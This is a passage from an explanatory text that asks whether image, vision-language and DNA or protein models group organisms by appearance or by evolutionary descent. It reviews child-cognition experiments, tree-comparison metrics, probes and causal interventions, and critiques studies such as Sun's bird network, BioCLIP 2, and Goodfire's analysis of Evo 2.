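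The experimenter also supplied the names, so the results show how children use a category they have heard named, not whether they can find it for themselves. A shared name might work as one more surface feature, so Gelman and Markman tried different words for the same category, such as "rabbit" and "bunny". Children still chose by category 63% of the time. That is above chance, but not far from the 57% in a game where children only had to pick a coloured dot for each picture and category was irrelevant.

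In experiments published in 1989, the psychologist Frank Keil told children about animals that surgeons had altered to look like another species. JoVE, a publisher of filmed experiments, demonstrates a version in which the child hears that doctors shaved off some of a raccoon's fur, dyed the rest black, bleached a white stripe down its back and put a sack of smelly stuff inside it. The child then says whether the animal is a skunk or a raccoon. Keil scored an answer 1 if the child thought the animal had changed kind, 2 if the child was unsure, and 3 if the child thought it had not changed.

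Asplin (1998), in *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects*, estimated Keil's averages from his graphs. The averages for animals and other natural things rose from about 1.75 at age five to 2.5 at seven and 2.8 at nine. Those for artefacts, such as a coffeepot made into a bird feeder, stayed between 1.2 and 1.4. Older children thus thought that a raccoon was still a raccoon after surgery, but they did not think the same of the altered coffeepot.

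Asplin ran a version of the experiment and found the same pattern, but with much lower scores. On natural things that the participants knew, ten-year-olds averaged 1.35 and adults 1.78. Asplin's interviewer followed a fixed script, whereas Keil's interviewers challenged the children's answers and sometimes told them what kind of babies the animal had. The challenges may have made Keil's children think harder, or hinted at the answer he expected. Eight of Asplin's 45 participants consistently said that the animal had become the new kind but would have babies of the old kind. They would have been classed as following appearance if asked only what the animal was, and as following descent if asked only about its babies.

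Asplin also used animals that the participants were unlikely to know, such as the hoatzin, a bird that climbs trees with its wings. When asked about a hoatzin that surgeons had made to look like a goose, people gave much the same answers as they had about raccoons. Memorized facts about particular species cannot explain those answers. A test of an AI model also needs unfamiliar cases, so that the model can't rely on memorized facts.

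Also in 1989, Lance Rips published a study using stories in which the change went beyond appearance. In one, toxic waste makes a bird-like creature look and act like an insect, but it mates with one of its original kind and has bird-like young. On a scale from 1 (bird) to 10 (insect), people gave the creature an average of about 7.1 when Rips asked what it was typical of, and 4.5 when he asked what it was likely to be. In another story, the bird-like creature becomes insect-like by growing up. People rated the young creature 3.2 for typicality and 5.8 for category. In both stories, the typicality and category ratings fell on opposite sides of the midpoint, 5.5.

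The two category ratings are so close to the midpoint that they could be averages of opposite answers from two groups of people. Later experiments with similar stories found consistent differences between individuals, and the gap between typicality and category disappeared when separate groups of people gave the two ratings. Causal reasoning about the toxic waste story can also lead to more than one answer. A person who thinks the creature has become an insect may be judging by appearance, or may reason that the waste has rebuilt its insides. Anyone designing a dissociation test therefore has to specify which cause they are contrasting with appearance.

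Researchers have given similar tasks to language models, and have shown image models pictures that combine one animal's shape with another's texture. These pictures are unlike the ones the models were trained on, so a model might answer wrongly only because the picture is strange. Researchers can address this with a control like Gelman and Markman's, using equally strange pictures in which the cues agree. Even a well-controlled test shows only what determined the model's answer. A network that answers by texture may still have accurate information about shape in its embeddings.

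### Comparing embeddings with a family tree

Embeddings allow a test that doesn't depend on the model's final answers. A researcher chooses a set of species, averages the embeddings of many photographs or DNA sequences from each, and measures the distance between every pair of averages. Each pair of species also has a distance on the family tree, such as the time since their last common ancestor. If the model arranges species by descent, the two sets of distances should agree.

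Because the units differ, researchers often compare only the order of the distances. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each distance with its rank, from smallest to largest, and measures how well the two sets of ranks match. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose that the distances between a network's embeddings of the shark, goldfish, lungfish and cow exactly matched the earlier distances based on the ten characters. The table ranks the six pairs, and tied pairs share the average of their ranks.

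| Pair | Distance | Rank by distance | Rank by descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shark and goldfish | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Shark and lungfish | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Goldfish and lungfish | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Lungfish and cow | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Shark and cow | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Goldfish and cow | 9 | 6 | 2.5 |

The six distances gave the correct tree when we added them up in pairs, but the rank correlation computed from them is −0.43, which taken alone suggests that the network has learned nothing about descent. Unlike neighbour-joining, rank correlation does not account for how much the cow's lineage changed.

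It can therefore be better to build a tree from the embeddings and compare it with the accepted one. Each internal branch of a tree divides the species into two groups. The Robinson-Foulds distance counts the divisions that occur in only one of the two trees. A tree of *n* species without a marked root has at most *n* − 3 internal branches, so the distance is at most 2(*n* − 3). Dividing by this maximum gives the normalized distance, which is 0 for trees with the same branching and 1 for fully branched trees that share none of these divisions.

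On this measure, one misplaced animal can give a small tree the worst possible score. Adding a dolphin to the four animals gives the true tree two internal branches. One separates the cow and the dolphin from the rest, and the other separates the shark and the goldfish from the rest. If the embeddings put the dolphin beside the shark and every other animal where it belongs, the branches of the resulting tree separate the shark and the dolphin from the rest, and the lungfish and the cow from the rest. The two trees have no division in common, so their normalized distance is 4/4 = 1. In a tree of several hundred species, a single mistake usually increases the distance much less.

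A good score on either measure is weak evidence by itself, because relatives tend to look alike. An embedding that recorded only colour and body length would probably partly match the family tree. Researchers therefore need to calculate the same score for a crude measure of similarity, such as the difference between raw pixels or the number of mismatched letters in two DNA sequences. If raw pixels reach a rank correlation of 0.50 and the model reaches 0.55, resemblance may account for nearly all of the model's score. Pairs whose resemblance is a poor guide to their ancestry, such as the dolphin and the shark, are more informative than the average over all pairs.

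The data also contain less independent evidence than the number of pairs suggests. Forty species form 780 pairs, but each species appears in 39 of them, and close relatives provide largely the same evidence. Arcadia Science (2025), a biotechnology company, discusses an example from the biologist Joseph Felsenstein in which the apparent statistical power of a data set differs by a factor of about a hundred, depending on whether the analyst treats related species as independent.

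Distances can also differ between networks that do the same job equally well. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four artificial neurons that encode a direction on a circle. The neurons' preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and each neuron's response falls to zero when the input is 90 degrees from its preferred direction. If the preferred directions are north, east, south and west, the inputs "north" and "east" each activate a different single neuron, so their similarity is 0, on a scale where an input's similarity to itself is 1. If all four preferred directions turn by 45 degrees, each of these inputs activates two neurons equally, and their similarity is 0.5. A later layer could recover the direction perfectly in either case. A mismatch between a network's distances and a family tree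 therefore does not prove that the network lacks information about descent.

### Probes

Differences in colour or pose can also obscure the information about lineage in an embedding. A probe can still find it because it gives some of the numbers in an embedding more weight than others. Researchers leave the network's parameters unchanged, collect its embeddings of labelled inputs, train the probe to predict the labels from some of the embeddings, and test it on the rest. Most probes are linear, meaning they only multiply each number by a weight and add up the results, because a more powerful probe might compute the property rather than find it in the embedding.

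If a linear probe can pick out cetaceans in new pictures, the embeddings contain enough accessible information to identify them, but the network may not use it. A probe could probably tell day from night in the raw pixels of a photograph, even though the camera never calculated the time of day.

DNA provides a stronger version of this objection. If DNA changed only by one letter replacing another, we could write each sequence as a list with four numbers for every position, a 1 for the letter that occurs there and a 0 for each of the other three. Two sequences that differ at 30 positions then differ in 60 numbers, and the squared distance between their lists is 60. Because mutations accumulate, this distance would show roughly how long ago two lineages separated, at least until repeated changes at the same positions hid earlier ones. So one can estimate relatedness from the raw DNA without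 a trained model. Projecting the lists onto a few hundred random directions would roughly preserve the distances, so finding relatedness in a small part of an embedding is not much better evidence. Critics have raised this objection to claims about Evo 2, a model trained on DNA.

Researchers can partly answer this by running the same probe on the raw input and on a network of the same design with random parameters. If the probe does much better on the trained network, training has made the information more accessible. Researchers can also leave whole branches of the family tree out of the probe's training data, so that the probe cannot succeed just by matching each test species to a close relative. Neither control shows that the network uses the information.

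A probe's failure is not conclusive either. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) mention a network trained on the board game Othello. One analysis found that it encoded the state of the board in a non-linear form, which a linear probe would miss, though later work found a linear encoding as well.

A model can therefore contain information about a cause without using it in its own computation. People often say that a model "represents" something without making clear whether they mean that it contains the information or that it uses it. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) requires both. It defines part of a model as representing a concept only if that part is active when the concept applies, and if removing or changing it alters the role that the concept plays in the model's predictions.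 For example, if part of a network represents addition, removing that part should make the network lose its ability to add. A probe can provide evidence for the first condition but not the second.

### Interventions and causal abstraction

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers change that information inside the network and see what happens to the output. In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, they run the network on one input and record one part's activity. They then run it on another input, replace that part's activity with the recorded values, and let the later layers finish the calculation. The recorded values come from a real input, so the part is in a state it can normally reach, but its combination with the rest of the network's activity may still be unusual.

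Suppose a network answers questions about photographs, and a probe has found a direction in one layer that distinguishes cetaceans from fish. While the network processes a picture of a dolphin, a researcher replaces the value along that direction with the value from a picture of a tuna. If the network uses this information to work out whether the animal breathes air, its answer should change from yes to no. Its answer about the animal's colour should stay the same. If neither answer changes, the network either does not use that direction for these questions or has a second copy of the information elsewhere.

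Causal abstraction extends this to testing a whole hypothesis about how a network works. Geiger, Harding and Icard explain it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The task is to say whether the same relation holds within each of two pairs of objects. The answer is yes for two circles and two stars, and also for a circle with a square and a star with a moon, since the objects differ in both pairs. The answer is no for two circles and a star with a moon. A natural algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two results.

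To test whether a network implements this algorithm, researchers match each intermediate result with some part of the network. They then make the same swap in both. If the input is two circles and two stars, and they replace the result for the second pair with the one from a star and a moon, the algorithm's answer changes from yes to no. The network's answer should change too. If they take the result from two moons instead, neither answer should change. In the notation of Geiger and colleagues, the requirement is

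τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*)).

Here *L*ᵢ is the network after intervention *i*, *H* is the algorithm, ω(*i*) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's terms. Running the altered network and translating the result must give the same outcome as running the altered algorithm.

An intermediate result can correspond to several neurons rather than one. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, one neuron outputs how much the first number in a pair exceeds the second, or zero if it does not, and another neuron does the reverse. Both are zero only when the numbers are equal, so encoding "same" takes both neurons. Trained networks spread information more widely. In one that had learned the task, researchers could not match the algorithm to any sets of neurons. They succeeded after rotating the coordinates of a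 hidden layer, so that each intermediate result corresponded to a combination of many neurons.

A serious objection to this freedom to choose the translation is that, if the translation can be as complicated as one likes, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. Sutter and colleagues proved this in 2025 under fairly weak assumptions. Geiger and colleagues accept the result as a minimal sense of "implement", but they deny that such a match always explains what the network does. A good explanation should also predict behaviour on new inputs. For example, a child who solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing relations should also solve it with arrows that point up or down. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that locating an algorithm's variables by linear translations helps predict how a model will handle variants of a task, such as a price in Turkish lira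 instead of Canadian dollars. Predicting behaviour on new inputs seems to be the right standard, because a translation complicated enough to fit any algorithm is unlikely to meet it.

The method could compare two hypotheses about how a network answers questions about an animal's breathing, milk and bones. Under the first, the network infers each answer directly from visible features. Under the second, it uses visible features to infer the animal's lineage, then uses lineage to infer the answers. If the second hypothesis is right, changing the lineage variable should change all three answers together.

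The result still depends on which inputs the researchers use. With the photographs from the research ship, a variable that tracked only the railing could pass every swap, and the researchers might well label it "cetacean". To find out what it tracks, they would have to repeat the swaps with dolphins photographed from the beach and tuna photographed beside the railing.

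## Do models trained on photographs sort organisms by looks or by descent?

Models trained on photographs sort organisms mostly by looks, but related organisms look alike often enough that the groups resemble a biologist's classification. In the largest study, *Quantifying Avian Morphological Evolution through Deep Representation Learning*, Sun (2026) trained a ResNet34, a standard 34-layer image network, to name more than 10,000 bird species, and then examined which species it treated as alike.

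### Ten thousand species of birds

The photographs came from a public collection of about 4.8 million. Sun deleted duplicates and pictures without birds, and trained the network with flat labels. Each of the thousands of species was a separate category, and no label indicated its genus, family or order. The network named 87.6% of the validation photographs correctly.

The network's last layer contains a list of 512 weights for each species, which the network uses to calculate the species' score from a photograph's embedding. Species with similar lists therefore get high scores from similar photographs. Sun compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Sun then clustered the species by average linkage, also called UPGMA, the method that pairs the goldfish with the lungfish. The analysis was therefore phenetic,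 except that training had chosen the characters and their weights.

A branch of the resulting tree counted as consistent if more than 85% of its species belonged to one family or one order (an order is a group of related families, such as the owls). At the family level, 391 branches were consistent, with 474 outliers. At the order level, 94 were consistent, with 533 outliers. Those 533 are only about 5% of all the species, but the share could not have been high, because a branch with 15% or more outliers does not count as consistent. Ornithologists recognize fewer than 50 orders of birds, so the clustering must have split some orders across several of the 94 branches.

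The errors follow appearance and way of life. Tinamous are plump ground birds of Central and South America, related to ostriches, rheas and kiwis. The network's tree keeps the ostriches, rheas, cassowaries and kiwis together but puts the tinamous deep among the landfowl, the order of pheasants and quails. It also puts buttonquails, lyrebirds and some ground cuckoos there, though none are landfowl. It places swifts beside swallows, which also catch insects in flight. Owls are grouped with hawks and falcons, which have similar hooked beaks and forward-facing eyes, and with nightjars, which have similar large eyes and camouflaged plumage. The tree places penguins near auks and petrels, and Sun takes this as a sign that the network relies more on body plan than on texture.

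Birds that look different can also be closely related. The vangas of Madagascar are a family of 39 species, some of which look like shrikes and others like flycatchers or finches. They are among the five families whose members differ most in the network's representations, after adjusting for family size. Biologists recognized four of those five families only recently, from molecular evidence.

The network grouped many extinct bird species together by a property of their pictures rather than of the birds, possibly because the collection shows them as skeletons or artists' reconstructions. Sun left all the extinct species and some newly described ones, 249 in total, out of later analyses.

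Sun measured phylogenetic signal in 198 species with known positions on a dated genetic tree. The statistic, *K*, is 1 if relatives are as similar as they would be had their traits drifted at random along the tree, and lower if they are less similar. The network's *K* was 0.415, and the highest value from 999 shuffles of the species' names was 0.363, so the signal is real but modest. The gap may be narrow partly because the network puts most species almost equally far apart, so shuffling the names changes little. The average angle between two species' lists is about 90 degrees, and it is typically about 69 even within a family or order.

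### Did the network separate inherited from convergent traits?

Sun also claims that the network separated the traits that birds inherited from those that evolved convergently. The evidence comes from rotating the data so that the first axis has as much phylogenetic signal as possible, the second has as much as possible of what remains, and so on. On the first axis, *K* is 2.08. Sun reasons that if the network had mixed the two kinds of trait, *K* would be about the same on every axis.

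However, the method uses the known tree to choose its axes, so it will find a gradient in almost any data. With shuffled names, *K* on the first axis still reached 1.33, far above the 0.363 for all axes together. The real value of 2.08 is higher still, which is good evidence that one direction in the data follows descent, but it does not show that convergent traits lie along the other directions.

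The first axis is also closely tied to how birds live. A bird's main lifestyle, such as aerial or aquatic, accounts for 32% of the variation along this axis, feeding niche for 27% and habitat for 25%. These circumstances produce convergent evolution, so an axis free of convergent traits should probably depend on them less.

Whether a trait is inherited or convergent depends on which two species one compares, so it isn't clear that traits could be sorted onto separate axes. Every living swift inherited long, narrow wings from earlier swifts, yet the same wings are convergent with a swallow's. The method makes the axes orthogonal, so their orthogonality isn't evidence for Sun's conclusion that the two sorts of trait are "inherently orthogonal in the natural world". A better test would be to choose the axes using some branches of the evolutionary tree and apply them to others. If the tinamous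 then moved away from the landfowl and towards the ostriches, the claim would have real support.

### Butterflies and beetles

Museum photographs are easier to compare than pictures of wild birds, because the specimens lie in standard positions. Hoyal Cuthill, Guttenberg and Huertas (2024), in *Male and female contributions to diversity among birdwing butterfly images*, used 16,734 photographs from the Natural History Museum in London. They trained a network on sets of three photographs, two from one species and one from another, to place the two from the same species closer to each other than to the third. They then built a tree from the distances between species and compared it with 1,000 trees sampled from an analysis of four genes. The typical difference between the image tree and a genetic tree fell within the range of differences among the genetic trees.

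That is a better match than the bird network's, though the standard is lenient wherever four genes leave the relationships uncertain. The match also depended on when training stopped. The correlation between image distances and genetic distances rose quickly, peaked by about 500 epochs (passes through the training data) and then declined, while the network kept improving at its task until about epoch 3,000. Early embeddings had broad clusters for genus and sex. Later ones separated groups of similar species more clearly, but the deeper relationships became less apparent. Preserving what distant relatives have in common doesn't help a network tell species apart, which probably explains the decline.

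Todisco, Hoyal Cuthill and colleagues (2026), in *Integrative analyses reveal the evolution of the Old World Swallowtail*, adapted the birdwing network to swallowtails using 245 photographs. The average distances between embeddings had a correlation of 0.76 with genetic distances. This result rests on only six kinds of butterfly, which form 15 pairs, so one unusual kind could account for much of it. The researchers also did not calculate the correlation for a crude measure, such as pixel differences, for comparison. Distances between embeddings also increased with geographic distance, with a correlation of 0.34.

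*Heliconius* butterflies are a harder case because mimicry makes their looks a less reliable guide to descent. Populations of two distasteful species, *H. erato* and *H. melpomene*, have evolved matching warning patterns. Hunt, Reyes-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Deep Learning Derived Morphological Traits and Molecular Data for Total-Evidence Phylogenetics*, describe an earlier experiment in which a triplet-trained network's distances reflected the mimicry.

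Their own study used 13,887 photographs of rove beetles, seen from above with the backgrounds removed. They trained networks to bring photographs of the same genus together, trying six loss functions. They averaged each genus's embeddings into a list of 128 numbers, treated these numbers as characters, and inferred a tree by maximum parsimony. The table compares the results with a tree compiled by beetle experts. Like the Robinson-Foulds distance, the align score is lower for better trees, but it gives partial credit for branches that nearly match. For the photographs, each row shows the loss function with the lowest Robinson-Foulds distance.

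| Basis of the tree | Normalized Robinson-Foulds distance | Normalized align score |
|---|---|---|
| Random branching | 0.993 | 0.702 |
| Photographs, network trained on one subfamily | 0.877 | 0.506 |
| Photographs, network trained on all subfamilies | 0.829 | 0.531 |
| Seven genes | 0.382 | 0.141 |
| Seven genes and photographs | 0.309 | 0.121 |

A distance of 0.829 means that the tree shares roughly one division in six with the experts' tree, whereas the tree built from genes alone shares about three in five. Training on a single subfamily worked almost as well as training on all of them, so some of the learned features are useful for unfamiliar branches. Adding photographs to the genes seems to help a little, though Hunt and colleagues call the improvement minimal, and for ten of the twelve combinations of loss function and training set, the align score was within the margin of error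 for genes alone.

One problem is that the 128 numbers are not characters in a systematist's sense. Heat maps, a rough guide to which pixels influence a number, showed that one of the numbers depended mainly on the abdomen in some genera but on the narrow neck in the genus *Rugilus*. Parsimony can't be used to distinguish inherited from convergent similarity if the same number depends on the neck in one beetle and the abdomen in another.

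### What the labels supply

Even flat labels contain some information about descent. Male and female birdwings of the same species can look very different, but the network is trained to group them because a taxonomist has given them the same species label.

Labels for larger groups supply more information about descent. Hunt and colleagues describe a study of 75 families of bivalves, the animals that include clams and mussels. Its author was worried about convergent evolution and trained two more networks on the same photographs, using orders and subclasses as labels. The inferred relationships improved, even for families that these networks had not trained on. The labels could not have revealed where those families belonged, so they must have led the networks to give more weight to features already visible in the photographs.

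*BIOCLIP 2* (Gu, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) applied taxonomic labels on a much larger scale, to 214 million images of 952,257 taxa. The model uses CLIP's design, in which one network embeds pictures, another embeds text, and training moves each picture's embedding towards that of its own label and away from those of other labels. A label can include a common name, a scientific name and the taxonomic names at each rank from kingdom to species. Two finch species share nearly all of these rank names, so their labels tend to have similar embeddings, and training moves their pictures' embeddings towards the same region.

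In a plot of BioCLIP 2's embeddings, Darwin's finches line up by beak size, but in the original CLIP they don't. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the hierarchical labels, which they say encode functional and ecological information. But Darwin's finches all belong to one family, so the ranks from kingdom to family can group them together but can't order them. Their common names might, since three of the species are called the large, medium and small ground finch. Otherwise the order has to come from the pictures. Comparing the two models can't show whether the labels or the pictures are responsible, because BioCLIP 2 was trained on different pictures as well as different labels. Nor does an order by beak size show that the model sorts finches by descent, since beak size reflects what a finch eats, and two finches with similar beaks need not be each other's closest relatives.

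Some other distinctions clearly come from the pictures. The taxonomic labels do not mention sex or stage of life, yet BioCLIP 2's embeddings separate males from females and young from adults. These differences lie roughly at right angles to the differences between species, and the separation improves with more training data. Gu and colleagues prove that this type of training favours the right-angle arrangement once the species are well separated.

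Other researchers build the evolutionary tree into the model. Khurana, Daw and colleagues (2024) did this in *Hierarchical Conditioning of Diffusion Models Using Tree-of-Life for Studying Species Evolution*. They used diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. To specify which of 38 fish species to draw, they gave the model four lists of 128 numbers, one for each of four levels of ancestry. Species that shared an ancestor at a given level had identical lists for that level.

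The agreement with the tree is therefore built into the model and is not a finding. Using the tree also hardly affected the quality of the pictures. On a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images, where lower is better, the model scored 11.38, against 11.46 for one with flat labels. The tree does, however, let researchers experiment. If they replace a fish's species-level list with noise, the generated pictures should look like a mixture of its close relatives. When they tried this, a classifier's responses shifted towards species on the same branch. They can also swap in the list of a neighbouring branch and see which features change. These features are only candidates for derived states, because a branch's list can encode anything its members have in common in the photographs, including similarities that evolved separately.

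Brandenburg, Hack and Mosig (2025), in *A quartet-based approach for inferring phylogenetically informative features*, put the tree into the loss function instead. They argue that a network trained only to classify learns features with little information about descent, since nothing in its task calls for any. Their method uses the same arithmetic as the shark, goldfish, lungfish and cow, whose distances added up in pairs to 8, 12 and 12. When distances fit a tree exactly, the two larger totals are equal. If species *i* and *j* belong on one side of the tree and *k* and *l* on the other, the error is

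e = ½ [D(*i*,*l*) + D(*j*,*k*) − D(*i*,*k*) − D(*j*,*l*)],

where D is the distance between two embeddings, and training reduces the square of *e*. For the four animals, *e* is (12 − 12)/2 = 0. If a network were struck by the resemblance between the two fish and put them at a distance of 2 instead of 4, *e* would be (10 − 12)/2 = −1, and training would push them apart again.

Brandenburg and colleagues tested this on RNA sequences from 13 species of bacteria, not on photographs. The learned distances closely matched the reference tree, but the researchers had built that tree from the same sequences by neighbour-joining, so the sequences certainly contained the information needed to recover it. Photographs might not. A network trained on only a few species could also reduce its loss by recognizing each one and assigning it the right place in the tree. Only a test on species from branches left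 out of training would show whether it had found inherited features.

### General models and look-alikes

Many people now identify organisms with vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of these models on a benchmark called Bio-VQA. All 18 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so the results don't show how the leading closed models would do.

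On 100,000 pictures of plants and animals, the models named the correct phylum 72.5% of the time on average, the family 38.2% and the species, by its scientific name, 12.3%. But a model that always answered "Chordata" would score 50% on phylum, because half of the pictures show chordates, the phylum that includes all vertebrates. The best of these models named 26.9% of the species, while BioCLIP 2 named 54.4%. BioCLIP 2 had two advantages, since it was trained on the collection the pictures came from and chose its answers from a fixed list.

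These scores measure memory for names as well as perception. The models gave an organism's correct common name 3.9% of the time without options and 64.5% of the time when choosing from four names. A correct answer about a phylum is also weak evidence that a model groups pictures by descent, because the model may recognize a beetle by its looks and have learned from text that beetles are arthropods.

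Bio-VQA also has a test that separates appearance from individual identity, though not from descent. The models saw two photographs of whale sharks, belugas, hyenas, leopards or zebras and had to say whether both showed the same animal. For the hardest pairs, Rayeed and colleagues used another network's embeddings to find different animals that looked alike and photographs of the same animal that looked different. On these pairs, 17 of the 18 models answered "same" more often for different animals than for the same one, though most did better than chance on random pairs. They evidently relied more on overall appearance, such as pose and lighting, than on the stripes, spots or scars that identify an animal. MegaDescriptor, a specialist model for recognizing individual animals, failed in the same way on zebras. The benchmark has no human scores for comparison, so some pairs may be too hard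 for anyone.

Rayeed and colleagues mention cryptic species, which can look identical in a photograph, as one reason BioCLIP 2 misses so many names. A more detailed label can't help a model identify a new photograph if the difference between the species isn't visible in it. Sun's bird network also grouped some recently separated cryptic species together, although a shortage of pictures may have contributed. Biologists often need DNA to tell such species apart.

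## Do models trained on DNA and protein sequences recover descent?

Models trained on DNA and protein sequences have better evidence about descent than models trained on photographs. In 2025, one research group reported that the embeddings of a DNA model called Evo 2 arrange bacteria almost exactly as their family tree does, while another found that the embeddings of several sequence models, including Evo 2, produce poor trees. Both findings can be right, because the groups used different sequences and different measures of success.

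### Evo 2's map of the bacteria

The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, trained Evo 2 on more than nine trillion letters of DNA and RNA from all domains of life. The model predicts each letter from the letters before it. Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of the institute, says in its article *AI can now model and design the genetic code* that Evo 2 has "a generalist understanding of the tree of life".

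Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, worked with Arc to interpret Evo 2. Later in 2025 it looked for the tree in the model's embeddings, using more than 2,400 species from the Genome Taxonomy Database, which includes an evolutionary tree of bacteria. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) describes the method and tries to reproduce the results. For each species, the researchers select stretches of 4,000 letters that together cover about 5% of the genome. They run each stretch through Evo 2 and record the activity of layer 24 (of 32) over the last 2,000 letters, so that the model has at least 2,000 letters of context at every recorded position. They then average over positions and over stretches to get one embedding of 4,096 numbers per species.

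The simplest measure of distance between two species is the angle between their embeddings. But angles may distinguish poorly between distant and very distant relatives, since the embeddings can be roughly at right angles in both cases. Goodfire therefore linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route between species along these links. This geodesic distance is like the distance from London to Sydney over the Earth's surface instead of through its interior.

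Goodfire also trained a linear map that reduces each embedding to a few numbers, so that the angles between species match their distances on the tree. This gives a flat subspace, where species can be compared without finding shortest routes. The map is a kind of probe, because it is trained to match the tree. Goodfire left whole branches out of the training data, about 20% of the species, and tested the map on them.

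The table compares the two teams' results. Pearson correlation is 1 when two sets of distances fall exactly on a rising straight line.

| Distance between species | Correlation with tree distance | Goodfire | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle between embeddings | Spearman | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Geodesic distance | Pearson | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Angle in the learned subspace | Pearson | 0.98 | 0.50 |

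The reproduction took four and a half days on one graphics processor. The team used 2,458 species, about 2.3% of those in the tree, from three files of Evo 2's training data, and suspects that these files overrepresent well-studied lineages. Goodfire had not specified which species it used or several of its settings. The team considers the reproduction a qualitative success because the major classes of bacteria form visible clusters.

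Its 0.50 for the learned subspace is weak evidence against Goodfire. The team measured it on the same species it trained the map on, which should have raised the score. Each embedding has 4,096 numbers and there were only 2,458 species, so a linear map could in principle send those species to any positions, whatever Evo 2 had learned. A low score on the training data therefore suggests a problem with the fitting. The gap in the first row is harder to dismiss, because that comparison involves no fitting. Unless one of the teams made a mistake, the choice of species or the processing must matter a great deal.

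Data from a later stage of Evo 2's training also contains tags, about every 131,000 letters, that name an organism's domain, phylum and lower ranks. The reproduction kept these tags out of the sequences it analysed, but during training Evo 2 could have lowered its loss by associating each tag with the DNA that followed it. So it is not quite accurate to say that the model learned about lineages from DNA alone.

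### Could letter frequencies explain the result?

Genomes differ in how often each letter occurs. G and C make up about a quarter of the letters in some bacteria and about three quarters in others. Related organisms tend to have similar frequencies, partly because they inherited similar machinery for copying and repairing DNA. The frequencies of short sequences are even more distinctive. *DNABERT-S* describes the frequencies of the 256 possible four-letter sequences as a simple and effective way to represent a species' DNA. It also reports that embeddings from a neural network trained on these frequencies were worse than the frequencies themselves.

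Goodfire's averaging rules out the simple explanation that the embeddings reflect a position-by-position comparison, because stretches from different places in different genomes mostly do not contain the same genes. But averaging preserves genome-wide frequencies. *Deep Generative Models for Phylogenetic Inference with Complex Evolutionary Processes* (2026) points out that if the embedding of each position represents only its letter, the average over a long sequence reflects only the proportions of the four letters. In that study's data, those proportions were nearly the same for every species, so averaging destroyed the useful information. Across whole bacterial genomes, these proportions vary much more, so the same averaging would leave a good clue to descent.

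Letter frequencies partly reflect ancestry, but they are surface features and can evolve convergently. Several lineages of bacteria that live inside insect cells have independently evolved small genomes rich in A and T. A model that relied on letter frequencies would tend to group these lineages together, as the bird network grouped swifts with swallows.

Frequencies alone may not produce a correlation as high as 0.98 on unfamiliar branches. Researchers could test this by training the same kind of linear map on the 256 frequencies and leaving out the same branches. If this map did nearly as well, Goodfire's result would show little about descent beyond what can be learned by counting four-letter words.

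### Trees from single proteins

The conflicting result comes mainly from protein language models. A protein is a chain built from 20 standard kinds of amino acid, and these models learn by predicting hidden or upcoming amino acids in the chain. In *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models*, Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2025) embedded sets of related proteins, built a tree for each set from the distances between the embeddings by neighbour-joining, and compared it with a reference tree. Their reference trees were 1,533 trees from published studies, collected in the TreeBase database, and 9,586 trees of animal gene families from the TreeFam database.

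The table gives normalized Robinson-Foulds distances, where lower is better. Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two sequences differ. The classical method aligns the sequences, inserting gaps so that positions with a common origin line up, then builds a tree by approximate maximum likelihood. Phyla is Ektefaie and colleagues' own model.

| Method | TreeBase | TreeFam |
|---|---|---|
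| Classical alignment and tree search | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Phyla | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Hamming distance | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ProGen2-Large | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| ESM2 (650 million parameters) | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| ESM3 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Evo 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Ektefaie and colleagues conclude that existing protein models consistently fail to recover evolutionary trees and do no better than Hamming distance. That is true on TreeBase, where even the classical method gets only about a third of the branches right. But on TreeFam, six of the seven protein models they tested beat Hamming distance. The models fail there only when compared with the classical method, which recovers about two thirds of the branches, while ESM2 recovers one third.

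Hamming distance may also be a weaker baseline than it seems. If the researchers computed it on unaligned sequences, a single insertion could make two nearly identical sequences look very different. For example, KVLAT and GKVLAT differ by one added amino acid, but they don't match at any position when compared from the left. Counting mismatches after alignment would measure overall similarity more fairly.

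Evo 2's score of 0.84 is the hardest in this table to interpret, because Evo 2 is a DNA model and Ektefaie and colleagues do not explain how they gave it proteins. If they gave it the letters for amino acids, its input was unlike the DNA it was trained on. The score is therefore weak evidence against Goodfire's 0.98.

Another part of the benchmark uses the same database of bacteria as Goodfire. Ektefaie and colleagues took ten organisms from each of 50 groups, averaged each organism's embeddings over 120 proteins, and sorted the organisms into 50 clusters. A score of 1 meant that no cluster mixed groups. Over five samples, Evo 2 averaged 0.82 when the groups were species but only 0.58 when they were classes, a much higher rank. Random clusters of ten would score about 0.44, so Evo 2 grouped organisms by species fairly well but was not far above chance at grouping them by class.

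### Training a model to build trees

Phyla does better than the other protein models, though it has only 24 million parameters. It processes a whole set of related proteins together, and its training uses the same arithmetic as the example of the shark, goldfish, lungfish and cow. Any four proteins can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and each division has a total distance within its pairs. Training rewards Phyla when the same division has the smallest total in both its embeddings and the reference distances.

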